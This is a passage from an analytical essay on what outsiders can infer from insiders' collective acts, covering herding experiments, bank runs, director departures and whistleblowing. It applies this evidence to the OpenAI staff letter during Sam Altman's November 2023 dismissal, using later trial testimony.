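Participants also get practice, typically playing 15 to 30 rounds and learning the right answer after each one. Few employees live through more than one boardroom crisis, and they may never find out who was right. If people still treat copied guesses as independent after a dozen rounds of feedback, employees with no feedback are unlikely to do better.

The stakes in these experiments are a dollar or two, and nobody's career depends on the outcome. The closest substitute for career pressure is paying people to agree, and the experiments that did this suggest that career pressure would make herds form earlier and last longer. Selling shares is different from signing because the price moves as people act. Drehmann, Oechssler and Roider found in *Herding and Contrarian Behavior in Financial Markets* that a flexible price prevented herding.

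Everyone in these experiments has to choose, publicly and in a random order. Employees can avoid a letter altogether, and an organiser can decide whom to approach first. In the experiments, a die roll determines the urn and nobody tries to steer the early guesses, whereas a lab's leaders can release some facts and withhold others to influence the first few choices. If someone picked the first signatories of a letter for their influence, outsiders should discount later names more heavily than the experimental results alone would suggest.

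## Field evidence on herds and on informed insiders

Outside the laboratory, researchers can't see anyone's private signal. When hundreds of people make the same choice, they may have copied one another, shared a taste, or read the same news. To isolate imitation, researchers need a setting where chance or a strict rule decides who sees whose choices.

### Songs, dishes and kidneys

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) set up a website that offered 48 songs by unknown bands and randomly assigned each visitor to one of nine groups. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The other eight, which the researchers called worlds, also saw how often earlier visitors in their own world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero. Since the worlds had the same songs and similar people, neither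 quality nor shared taste could explain why a song did much better in one world than in another.

The experiment had two versions, with 14,341 participants in total. In both versions, downloads were more concentrated on a few hits in each of the eight worlds than in the independent group. A song's share of downloads also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were stronger in the second version, which listed songs in order of popularity. Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs, as judged by the independent group, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

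Anyone who saw only one world would have thought its hits were the obvious winners. Outsiders who read a staff letter from an AI lab are in the same position, because they see only one of the ways events could have gone.

In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a 2008 follow-up with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts inverted the songs' true popularity ranking partway through the experiment. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

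Music has no right answer, though, and people may enjoy a song more because others like it. Cai, Chen and Fang (2009), in *Observational Learning*, came closer to isolating what people learn from others' choices. They ran an experiment in a chain of Sichuan restaurants in Beijing with about 60 hot dishes on the menu. At five branches, randomly chosen tables had a plaque naming the previous week's five best-selling dishes. At four other branches, randomly chosen tables had a plaque naming five "sample dishes", including the branch's three best sellers, without identifying them as popular. The popularity plaque raised demand for the listed dishes by 13 to 20%. The sample plaque had no significant effect, so diners were responding to other people's choices, not just to seeing a dish's name. The earlier customers had gone home, so there was little pressure to conform, although the experiment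 didn't test this directly.

The plaque had a moderate effect. In the working paper, Cai and colleagues estimate that about 16% of tables without a plaque ordered any given top-five dish, and that the plaque raised this by about 2 percentage points. Roughly one in nine orders for these dishes at tables with a plaque was therefore due to the plaque.

Infrequent customers seemed to respond more, though the evidence was modest. Bookwala, Gallemore and Gómez-Miñambres (2022), in *The influence of food recommendations*, found that a "most popular" label raised demand only among customers from outside the region. If people who know the least themselves copy others the most, employees who know nothing about a board's reasons are the most likely to follow their colleagues in judging those reasons.

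*The Sound of Silence* (Zhang, 2009) studies a decision with much higher stakes, whether to accept a kidney from a deceased donor in the United States. The allocation system ranks compatible patients and offers each kidney to them in order. A patient who receives an offer knows that everyone ahead in the queue refused it, but confidentiality rules prevent them from learning why. Nobody gains by refusing merely because others did, so payoff externalities and social pressure are unlikely to explain repeated refusals.

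Zhang analysed 9,384 decisions in one Texas region. Patients accepted only 2.9% of offers, and the average accepted kidney went to the 34th patient in the queue. The data included 58 pairs of kidneys from the same donor, with the same recorded clinical characteristics. On average, the kidney accepted earlier in each pair went to the 30th patient and the other to the 45th. Zhang treats this 15-place gap as initial evidence of imitation, but it is weaker than it looks, because one kidney in a pair will usually be accepted earlier by chance. If every patient independently had a 2.9% chance of accepting, the average gap would be about 34 places.

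Each earlier refusal was also associated with about 1.4% lower odds of acceptance, after adjusting for the recorded characteristics of the patient and kidney. At that rate, the odds after 30 refusals would be about a third lower. But kidneys with a defect missing from the data would also be refused more often, which could produce the same pattern. Zhang therefore compared a model in which all patients know about such defects with one in which they become more doubtful as refusals accumulate. The second model fitted the data clearly better, though the comparison depends on assumptions about how quality and doctors' opinions vary.

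Some refusals mattered more than others. Patients with a perfect tissue match go to the top of the queue, so their refusal suggests that something is seriously wrong with the kidney. Patients in the next dozen places refuse almost everything because they will soon get another offer, so their refusals reveal little.

Zhang then simulated how often patients would choose wrongly, compared with what they would do if they knew each kidney's true quality.

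| What a patient knows | Wrong refusals | Wrong acceptances | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only their own doctor's opinion | 3.9% | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Also that earlier patients refused | 10.1% | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Also what earlier patients' doctors thought | 1.3% | 1.4% | 2.7% |

Seeing earlier refusals hardly reduced the total number of errors, because it mostly replaced wrong acceptances with wrong refusals. Sharing the doctors' opinions removed three-quarters of the errors, although the simulation assumes patients would pass those opinions on truthfully. By the same reasoning, outsiders would learn far more from ten employees who each described their own evidence than from a long list of names.

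### One bank, two runs

Unlike patients in the kidney queue, who know little about why others refused a kidney, bank employees may know a good deal about their own bank. In *A Tale of Two Runs*, Iyer, Puri and Ryan (2016) checked whether employees acted on what they knew, using the records of every account at an Indian cooperative bank that suffered one run when it was sound and another when it was insolvent.

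The first run came in March 2001, after a larger bank in the same city failed amid rumours that it had lent heavily to a stockbroker. The bank in the study had no financial links with the failed bank and no investments in shares, and the run ended by itself within days. The second run followed years of bad management. In November 2008 the central bank audited the books and found that the bank was insolvent, mainly because of two very large unsecured loans. It kept this finding private. On 28 January 2009 newspapers reported restrictions on the bank, and depositors rushed to withdraw.

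Iyer and his co-authors counted a depositor as running if they withdrew at least half of their balance within a week. About 4% of depositors with insured balances did so in each run, so an outsider could not have told the sound bank from the insolvent one by counting them. The runs differed in which depositors took part. The table's figures are approximate because they add the estimated effect of belonging to each group to a 4% baseline.

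| Depositors | Ran when the bank was insolvent | Ran when the bank was sound | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and their families | 6% | 1.5% | 4 |
| Borrowers and their families | 9% | 3% | 3 |
| People with more than the insured amount | 25% | 13% | 2 |
| Other depositors | 4% | 4% | 1 |

Staff and borrowers were less likely than others to run when the bank was sound and more likely when it was insolvent. An outsider who thought the bank had a 20% chance of being insolvent should have raised that estimate to 50% after learning that one staff member had run.

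A staff member who left their money in the bank revealed very little about its solvency. About 94% of staff did so during the week of the second run, compared with 98.5% in the first, a ratio of 0.95. Some of the 94% may have already made withdrawals, but the figure is still striking for employees of an insolvent bank. It is a reason not to treat employees' decisions to stay at a lab as evidence that the lab is safe.

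Staff were also the first to react to the secret audit. They were about four times as likely as other depositors to make a large withdrawal around the time of the audit, and again just before the news broke, but no more likely in the weeks between. By the time the newspapers reported the trouble, balances in current and savings accounts had fallen by 16%.

Staff and borrowers may differ from other customers in ways unrelated to what they know, such as being more loyal, better educated or shorter of cash. To account for fixed differences like these, Iyer and colleagues compared the same people across the two runs. Relative to other depositors, staff were about 5 percentage points more likely to run when the bank was insolvent than when it was sound, and borrowers were 12 points more likely. The bank didn't lay off staff until February 2010, so staff weren't withdrawing because they had lost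 their jobs. The regional economy was growing strongly during both runs, so shared hardship is also an unlikely explanation.

Even so, this evidence comes from two events at one bank, eight years apart. Borrowers had an extra reason to run from an insolvent bank because they were about to lose their lender. Depositors also influenced one another. A depositor became nearly three times as likely to make a large withdrawal once someone in their circle of introductions had made one, so several staff withdrawals might be weaker evidence than the same number of independent signals.

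Other depositors had habits that didn't depend on the bank's condition. In both runs, long-standing customers were less likely to withdraw their money, and people who used their accounts heavily were more likely to. Outsiders may similarly learn little from whether a lab employee stays or leaves if that employee has stayed through every previous dispute or changes jobs every year.

The bank's staff acted privately and with their own money, so they had no reason to care how a withdrawal would look to colleagues. The nearest equivalents at a lab are private choices, such as whether to take an outside job offer or sell shares. Outsiders rarely see these choices, so they mostly have to judge by public acts such as signing a letter.

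### Directors who leave early

Independent directors sit on a company's board but do not work for it. They see confidential papers and usually have less to lose by leaving than employees do. Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2017), in *Do Independent Director Departures Predict Future Bad Events?*, studied companies whose independent directors left unexpectedly. These companies later had worse stock returns and operating results, made worse acquisitions, and were more likely to restate their earnings, face shareholder lawsuits or suffer an extreme fall in their share price.

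The departures might have caused the trouble, for example by leaving the chief executive with less supervision. To test this, the researchers looked at directors who had died. A death removes a director just as a resignation does, but the director doesn't choose its timing. If losing a director caused the trouble, similar trouble should also follow deaths. Gocek (2017), summarising the paper for the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, reports that directors leave because they anticipate bad events, and that their departures don't cause those events.

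*The dark side of outside directors*, the 2010 version of the paper, argues that directors who expect bad news have reason to leave, either to protect their reputations or to avoid extra work. A departure for these selfish reasons is still evidence of trouble, because they apply only when a director expects it. As with an employee's grievance, the strength of the evidence depends on whether the person would have left anyway.

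### Buying, selling and complaining

Executives of listed US companies have to report trades in their own company's shares, so researchers have many trades to study. Lakonishok and Lee (2001), in *Are Insider Trades Informative?*, found that insiders' purchases predicted later returns but their sales did not. An executive may sell to buy a house, pay a tax bill or spread risk, whether or not the company is in trouble. Executives have fewer reasons to buy more shares, since they already depend on the company for their salary.

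Cohen, Malloy and Pomorski (2012), in *Decoding Inside Information*, separated insiders who traded in the same month year after year from those with no such pattern. The routine trades did not predict returns, while a portfolio based on the others earned abnormal returns of about 0.8% a month. Most share sales by staff at a private lab resemble the routine trades, because the company decides when to hold a tender offer and employees may have waited years for one. An outsider can therefore infer little from many employees selling.

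Evidence is mixed on whether ordinary employees' investment choices predict how their employer's shares will do. Huddart and Lang (2003), in *Information distribution within firms*, studied when more than 50,000 employees at seven companies exercised their stock options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price). Junior employees' decisions predicted later returns about as well as senior employees' did. But Benartzi (2001), in *Excessive Extrapolation and the Allocation of 401(k) Accounts to Company Stock*, found that employees put about 40% of their discretionary retirement contributions into their employer's shares if those shares had done very well over the previous ten years, and about 10% if they had done very badly. These choices did not predict later returns. Employees seem to know something about how business is going, but also to wrongly treat a long rise in the share price as a reason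 to expect further gains. Staff who keep their shares in a lab whose valuation has risen many times over may be making this mistake.

Employees also review their employers anonymously on Glassdoor. In *Tone at the Bottom*, Campbell and Shang (2022) used the text of these reviews to measure the risk of corporate misconduct. Their measure helped predict violations beyond what a company's performance and record already suggested. Anonymous reviewers have less reason to misrepresent their views than people signing a letter. However, an outsider usually can't tell whether a reviewer saw anything relevant, or even worked at the company.

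### Who exposes fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined all reported fraud cases in large US companies between 1996 and 2004 to identify who had exposed each one. In the working-paper version, they credit employees with 19% of cases, industry regulators with 16% and the media with 14%, and no single group accounted for more than a fifth.

Employees were the largest of these three groups, but somebody else exposed about four out of five of the frauds in the sample. If no employee ever accuses an honest company, the absence of an employee whistleblower has a likelihood ratio of 0.81 for fraud, which would lower an outsider's estimate of the probability of fraud from 20% to only about 17%. The true ratio is probably closer to 1, because the sample leaves out frauds that nobody exposed, including those where every employee kept quiet.

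Employees who know about fraud have good reason to keep quiet. Business Ethics' *Who Detects Corporate Fraud?* (2010) quotes the researchers' conclusion that employees "seem to lose from whistle blowing". The exception is fraud against the government, where US law lets a person who brings evidence to court keep part of any money recovered. These rewards made employees more likely to come forward, and the researchers found no increase in frivolous suits.

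This bears on the earlier worry that outsiders would learn less from resignations if a donor replaced the shares that employees forfeit. Paying people to speak need not lead to many groundless complaints if a court examines each claim and they are paid only when it succeeds, but a donor who paid for every resignation would have no such check.

The fraud study can't give a full likelihood ratio for an employee's accusation. It starts from frauds that came to light, so it shows how often employees exposed them but not how often employees accused innocent companies.

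### Alarms that precede nothing

An act can be strong evidence of trouble and still be a false alarm most of the time. The largest body of evidence on this comes from *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, in which Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) used language models to search old newspapers and found 3,984 runs on individual US banks between 1863 and 1934. A run raised a bank's probability of failing that year by 38 percentage points, from a base rate of about 0.9%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 70. Yet most of the runs ended without a failure.

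The ratio of 70 also overstates what the depositors knew, because a run can help cause a bank to fail. Whether a bank survived a run depended heavily on its condition. After a run, 59% of banks in the weakest tenth failed, while those in the strongest tenth seldom did. Correia and colleagues also identified 53 runs on national banks that began with misinformation or confusion. Only 11% led to failure, and the banks that failed were already weak or fraudulent.

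Bank runs were less likely to end in failure when they followed runs on other local banks, and more likely to when they followed a rise in local business failures. So a wave of resignations at an AI lab should probably worry outsiders less if it follows a wave at another lab than if it follows a bad test result.

The other effects are much smaller than 70. At the Indian bank, the ratio for a staff member's withdrawal was about 4. For directors, suppose an unexpected departure doubles the risk of an earnings restatement in the following year from 3% to 6%. With these invented figures, 94 out of 100 such departures would be followed by a year without a restatement, even though the departures do predict restatements. An outsider could reasonably look more closely at all 100 companies without accusing any of them.

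The base rate matters too. The staff withdrawal that raised an outsider's estimate from 20% to 50% would raise an estimate of 1% to only about 4%. An insider's act is therefore most useful when outsiders already have some independent reason for concern.

These researchers could count false alarms because a bank fails or survives, and a company restates its earnings or doesn't. Fraud is harder to observe, but courts and regulators eventually confirm many cases. With catastrophic risk from AI, there may never be an outcome to check. If a lab's leaders halt a training run and nothing terrible happens, the halt may have prevented a disaster or there may have been no danger. If they go ahead and nothing terrible happens, they may have judged the risk correctly or been lucky.

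Suppose 20 insiders resign at different times, each over a different model that they correctly believe has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. If the risks are independent, there is a 36% chance that none of the 20 releases causes a disaster. All 20 resignations would then look like false alarms, even though every insider judged the risk correctly.

Researchers therefore can't estimate the likelihood ratio of a lab resignation for catastrophic danger, though they can estimate such ratios for bank failure. They could also estimate them for narrower claims that can be checked later. If an insider leaves saying that the lab skipped a promised test, had poor security or had not disclosed how a model behaved, documents or later incidents may show whether this was true. With enough cases, outsiders could learn how often such warnings are right. A good record on those claims would be a reason to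 take the same people's warnings of catastrophe more seriously, though it would not show that they can estimate its probability.

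## The dismissal of Sam Altman by OpenAI's board in November 2023

Outsiders can seldom check what the signers of a staff letter believed. Sam Altman's dismissal is a partial exception, because several people who took part in it testified under oath in 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded. Their testimony lets outsiders compare how the employees' letter looked at the time with what some signers and directors later said about it.

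### Five days

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed Greg Brockman as chairman. Altman and Brockman were the other two members. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University. In OpenAI's announcement, the directors wrote that they had acted after "a deliberative review process" and accused Altman of a lack of candour, but they gave no example of it. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and expressed "the utmost confidence" in her.

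The directors had expected Brockman to stay on as an employee, but he quit within hours. SiliconANGLE (2023), citing The Information, named three more people who left: Jakub Pachocki, the director of research; Aleksander Madry, who led a team evaluating potential risks from AI; and Szymon Sidor, a researcher who had been there for seven years. The board's complaint was about Altman's honesty with directors. Madry's expertise was in AI models, and he may have known no more about that complaint than his colleagues did, so his work on AI risk doesn't necessarily make his resignation better evidence about the decision than theirs.

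On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, sent staff a memo, which Axios printed in full in *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023). Lightcap wrote that the announcement "took us all by surprise". After several conversations with the board, he could say "definitively" that it had not fired Altman over malfeasance or the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. He blamed a breakdown in communication. Altman and Brockman were already pitching a new AI company to investors, according to a New York Times report cited in Fortune's (2023) timeline of the weekend.

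Altman went back to the office on Sunday to negotiate. The board turned him down that night and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the livestreaming company Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. Shear also denied that the board had removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety", in a post that Fortune (2023) quoted, and said he would not have taken the job without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models.

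Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then offered the staff jobs. According to the time stamps in *OpenAI's PR Challenge*, The Information reported Microsoft's hiring of Altman and Brockman at 12:17 a.m. on Monday, California time, and the staff letter at 6:49 a.m. The letter mentions the "newly announced" Microsoft subsidiary, so its final wording was almost certainly written after the announcement. About 500 people therefore seem to have signed it in one night. They had little time to look into the board's reasons, and the board had published nothing new about them.

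Murati and Sutskever were among the early signers of the staff letter, and Sutskever apologised publicly. On Tuesday the board agreed to rehire Altman, and OpenAI announced a new initial board of Bret Taylor, the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. By then the public had seen one vague accusation, two denials that safety was the cause, and a letter from nearly the whole staff. It had not seen Sutskever's memo to the board about Altman and did not know about Murati's complaints.

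### How many people signed

Reports of the number of signatures differ because journalists counted at different times and used different figures for the size of the company. Early on Monday the journalist Kara Swisher reported 505 signatures out of 700 employees, which Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) repeated. Fox Business's *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* gave a similar number of signatures but put the workforce at roughly 770, the figure later reports settled on. 505 signatures is 72% of 700 employees but 66% of 770.

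The published copy also listed fewer names than the real total. Silicon Republic (2023) counted 599 names on it when about 700 people had signed. People with direct knowledge told the Financial Times that the number had reached 747 by the end of Monday, according to a report reprinted in The Irish Times as *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The most often repeated figure is 745. On Tuesday, Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) reported "at least 725", which is consistent with either figure.

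The final share was therefore probably about 97%, and certainly above 90%. The difference between 745 and 747 signatures is trivial, but the number of people who did not sign is proportionally less certain. It was 23 on the highest count and could have been as many as 45 on the lowest. Refusals tend to be more informative than signatures when colleagues are under pressure to sign, but nobody has published how many refused and how many were asleep, ill or on leave.

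### Who had seen the board's evidence

According to Fortune (2026), Sutskever confirmed at the trial that he wrote a memo to the board in 2023 accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He and others had reportedly gathered about 70 pages of messages and documents. Murati had also recorded concerns, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. A few other executives may have known part of the evidence, but only five people clearly had first-hand knowledge of the complaints before the dismissal, and only two of them signed the letter.

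| Informed insider | In November 2023 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Helen Toner | Voted for the dismissal and held out against the letter | Testified to a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and resistance to oversight |
| Tasha McCauley | Voted for the dismissal and held out against the letter | Testified that directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them |
| Adam D'Angelo | Voted for the dismissal, held out, then joined the new board | Belonged to the board that backed Altman in March 2024 |
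| Ilya Sutskever | Wrote the memo, voted for the dismissal, then signed the letter | Testified that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed |
| Mira Murati | Accepted the interim post, then signed the letter | Testified that Altman did not always tell the truth |

At the time, Sutskever's signature looked like the most informative one on the list, because he had seen everything the board had and was publicly reversing his own vote. An outsider could reasonably have concluded that the accusations were false. Suppose there was a 90% chance that Sutskever would sign if he had decided the accusations were false, and a 20% chance if he still believed them. His signature would then be evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 4.5, that he had decided they were false.

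Sutskever's testimony suggests that the 20% is far too low. He signed because he thought the company would otherwise collapse, which was a reason to sign whether or not Altman had lied. If the probability is 70% instead, the ratio is only about 1.3. Outsiders had a hint of this in 2023, when Fung's *505 OpenAI employees threaten to quit* quoted Sutskever's apology. He regretted his "participation in the board's actions" and said he had never meant to harm OpenAI, but he didn't say that the board had been wrong about Altman.

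Murati's signature on the letter demanding Altman's return was similarly misleading, since it was evidently no sign that she considered him honest. In a video deposition for the trial, she said that Altman had once told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*, citing The Verge). She also accused Altman of having "undermined" her, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

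D'Angelo's conduct is better evidence in Altman's favor. In March 2024, after the law firm WilmerHale had finished reviewing the dismissal, Taylor announced that the board had "unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders, according to OpenAI. D'Angelo was on that board and had voted to dismiss Altman four months earlier. His later vote doesn't show whether he had changed his mind about the accusations after reading the review's findings, or still thought they were true but believed a second dismissal would wreck the company.

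All this testimony has weaknesses. The witnesses spoke more than two years after the events, in a lawsuit brought by Musk, who owns a rival AI company. Murati now runs a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab, and Toner and McCauley had their own decision to defend. But false testimony under oath is a crime, and Sutskever's memo would be harder to dismiss as an excuse he made up afterwards, because it predates both the dispute over the dismissal and the lawsuit. Bloomberg Government reported that he had been thinking about Altman's leadership for about a year before the vote.

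### Why people signed

Most of the reasons the signers gave in the letter concerned procedure. They objected to "the process" by which the board had removed Altman and Brockman. They accused the directors of failing to provide enough evidence for the claim about candour and of "negotiating in bad faith" with the company's executives. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* quotes their complaint that the board had replaced Murati within two days, against the company's interests. OpenAI's managers had learned of the dismissal from the public announcement, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

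Anger at how the board handled the dismissal plausibly explains some of what the signers demanded, but not all of it. Employees who saw their chief executive lose his job without explanation could reasonably wonder how the same directors would treat them, and the appointment of Shear surprised them again immediately before the letter. But a staff that cared only about procedure could have asked for the evidence, or for an independent inquiry while Murati stayed in charge of the company.

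The signers instead demanded Altman's reinstatement, which suggests confidence in him as a leader. Brockman and the three researchers had also resigned on Friday, before the letter or the Microsoft job offer existed. Many employees admired Altman and credited him with the company's success. Some of that support may reflect campaigning. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup". If those reports were accurate, staff were hearing Altman's side while knowing nothing about the board's case.

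Employees also had money at stake. The company had been preparing to let staff sell up to $1 billion of stock at a valuation of $86 billion, and the dismissal threw the sale into doubt, the Financial Times reported in an article that Today in the Markets reposted. Divided equally among 770 people, $1 billion is about $1.3 million each, but the amounts must have varied widely, since some people had worked there for years and others for weeks. After Altman returned, the investors planned to go ahead with the purchase.

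The timing makes the tender offer a plausible motive for signing the letter, but no public evidence shows how many employees signed because of it. Employees could have let colleagues sign and still sold their shares, so the sale probably mattered more by shaping their opinions than by giving them a direct reason to sign. An employee about to receive a life-changing sum had a strong reason to find the board's unexplained decision outrageous, and may have been sincere about it. Comparing the signing rates of employees who had shares to sell with those of recent recruits who had none would help show whether the sale affected signing, but nobody has published those rates.

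There is better evidence of pressure to sign. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who did not sign, later said there had been pressure to do so. Aschenbrenner agreed that the board should resign but objected that the letter did not call for an independent replacement. The signers did ask for two new "lead independent directors" and suggested Taylor and Will Hurd, a former congressman, so he presumably wanted stronger guarantees of independence. He refused to sign even though he agreed with one of the main demands, so the signatures are an incomplete record of what employees thought.

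Pressure on employees who had not signed the letter would have grown as more of their colleagues signed. When 505 of the 770 employees had signed, 265 had not. By the time 745 had signed, only 25 had not, and Altman looked increasingly likely to return and be able to see who they were. Toner said in 2024 that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support him. She had an interest in saying so, since the letter contributed to her losing her board seat. Mowshowitz suggests that a large share of the people who did not sign had left within six months. They might have left because colleagues shunned them, but people who disagreed with the company's direction would also have been more likely both to refuse to sign and to leave.

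Much of the reporting on motives at the time relied on unnamed sources. The Financial Times, for example, cited "people familiar with the situation" for its report that staff pressed Sutskever to change sides. Outsiders can't tell whether those people were signers, executives or friends of Altman. Aschenbrenner's account carries more weight in this respect because he gave his name, so readers can consider his other disagreements with OpenAI when judging it.

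### Whether they would have gone to Microsoft

The signers wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, and then that they would do so "imminently" unless the board gave in. The threat was credible because they could leave without risking unemployment. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had publicly promised jobs to any OpenAI staff who wanted to follow Altman. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, offered to match the salaries of OpenAI researchers, and an investor told the Financial Times that rivals were "crawling all over" the staff.

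Leaving would still have been expensive for anyone with OpenAI shares, unless Microsoft replaced those shares. The Decoder's *OpenAI crumbles in just three days* (2023) reports that when Nadella was asked on Monday whether the employees would move, he said it was up to them and OpenAI's management. The board was prepared to find out how many would leave, the Financial Times reported, but it gave in before anyone had to decide.

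The best evidence that many signers were bluffing comes from those who have since explained themselves. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, reportedly told the jury that she signed the threat to join Microsoft because she feared that staff would otherwise end up there, and she expected Microsoft to care even less about safety. Sutskever also signed, and since he wanted to save OpenAI, he is very unlikely to have wanted its staff to leave.

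Campbell had taken a side by the time she testified. She was one of twelve former employees who had filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit, according to Fortune (2025), and Musk's lawyers called her as a witness. But she reportedly said that Musk's own company, xAI, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI, which did not help the side that had called her. Her explanation also fits her later views. According to the Mendocino Voice, she was concerned that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. Anyone who read her signature as approval of the change of board would have misunderstood her.

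Sutskever and Campbell both describe the fear that sustains a bank run. Each employee's job was worth less if colleagues left, and rivals were already recruiting. The signers also wrote that board members had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Toner and her colleagues may have meant that a non-profit's duty is to humanity, not to the survival of a business, which would be a fair reading of OpenAI's charter. But to employees it must have sounded as though the directors would do nothing to stop a collapse. A letter committing everyone to leave or stay together was therefore useful even to people who mainly wanted to stay.

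The most direct evidence is for anger at the procedure, which the signers put in writing, and fear of collapse, which two of them later described. Those two are a tiny sample of the 745 signers, and each had either seen their decision turn out badly for safety or had to explain an embarrassing reversal. Financial motives are hard to separate from fear of collapse, because a collapse would have made the shares worthless. Pressure probably explains the last 200 signatures better than the first 500, but the first 500 came in overnight, and many people may have signed then because a manager or friend had just asked them to.

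### Whether safety motivated the dismissal

Most observers in November 2023 assumed the board had acted to slow AI development. Sutskever was known to worry about safety, Toner and McCauley had ties to people who took catastrophic risk seriously, and Fung reported that the crisis "appeared to revolve around" the pace and scope of AI development.

Nearly everyone who spoke to the board denied that it had dismissed Altman over safety. Lightcap and Shear did so within days, although both were trying to calm staff and customers. WilmerHale had much better access, conducting dozens of interviews and reviewing more than 30,000 documents. It also concluded that the board had not acted over product safety or security, nor over the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors. The firm found that the board's public statement "accurately recounted" its reasons, and attributed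 the dismissal to a loss of trust between the directors and Altman.

Court documents from the Musk case support a more personal explanation. On the Sunday of the crisis, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, emailed colleagues that Sutskever "had been increasingly at odds with his boss" (Internal Tech Emails, 2026). *OpenAI's Board Was Apparently Seething With Rage Before Sacking Altman* (Al-Sibai) summarises a New York Times report that Altman had also clashed with Toner over a policy paper she published that October. On this view, the directors were fighting for their own positions. But the clash over the paper can't have started Sutskever's concerns if he had been weighing them for a year, and Scott was giving Microsoft's best guess from outside the boardroom.

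The case for a safety motive became stronger once the directors gave details. In May 2024 Toner said in a podcast interview that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She also said he had not told the directors about ChatGPT before its release, or that he owned OpenAI's startup fund. McCauley testified that doubts about the board's ability to oversee the business were growing when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". Murati's account of the model that skipped review also involves both candour and safety.

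These accounts don't really contradict WilmerHale. Nobody has produced evidence that the board dismissed Altman because a particular model was dangerous or because he refused to slow down. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause". The directors seem to have concluded that they could not rely on what he told them, and part of their job was to make sure the company built a dangerous technology safely. A director who thinks that way can sincerely deny that there was a disagreement about safety and still believe the dismissal was necessary for safety. But the same complaints about honesty might have led to a dismissal at a company with harmless products, and it's impossible to say how much the danger of AI affected the vote.

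David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified as a paid expert for Musk, said that a non-profit's board should not tolerate a chief executive who releases a model without a required safety review and misleads others about it, even if the model turns out to be safe. His answer assumed that Musk's lawyers could prove those facts, which the jury never settled. The jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, as The American Lawyer's *Litigators of the Week* (2026) reports. The verdict for OpenAI therefore doesn't show that Altman was honest with the board or that the board was wrong to dismiss him.

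### The letter and the three tests of legitimacy

The employees' letter provided almost no information about whether the board had the authority to dismiss Altman. The signers had not disputed that authority, and WilmerHale later confirmed it. They called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI", a complaint about competence. They did show that the board's legal power was of limited use, because no bylaw can make employees stay. That limit matters a great deal to anyone designing a board to restrain an AI lab, but it doesn't affect whether the directors were entitled to vote as they did.

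The letter was good evidence about how the board had handled the dismissal. Employees had not seen the evidence against Altman, but they knew how they had learned of his dismissal and what explanation they had received. Suppose that a letter with these complaints would follow 70% of badly handled dismissals of a popular chief executive and 10% of well-handled ones. That ratio of 7 would raise an outsider's belief that the board had handled the matter badly from 50% to 88%. The accusation of bad faith in the negotiations deserves less weight, since only a few executives had taken part in them and the other signers were relying on their account.

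The letter should have barely changed outsiders' views on whether the board's accusations were sound. Almost none of the signers knew what Sutskever had written, and every motive described above could have led them to sign even if all of it was true. If the chance of such a letter was 80% with unfounded accusations and 60% with sound ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.3, an outsider who started at 50% should have lowered their confidence in the accusations to about 43%. The number of signatures hardly affects this estimate, because the last 700 signers had nothing to add to what the first few knew.

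Sutskever's original vote deserved more attention than it got. He was a founder of the company, worked for Altman every day, and was risking his position. If someone in his place would vote for dismissal 30% of the time when the accusations were sound and 5% of the time when they were not, the vote has a ratio of 6 in their favour. If he and Altman had fallen out, as Scott believed, the 5% might be 15%, which lowers the ratio to 2. That still outweighs the letter, since the two together would raise a starting probability of 50% that the accusations were sound to 60%. These figures are guesses, and a reader who thinks the quarrel fully explains his vote will put its ratio at 1.

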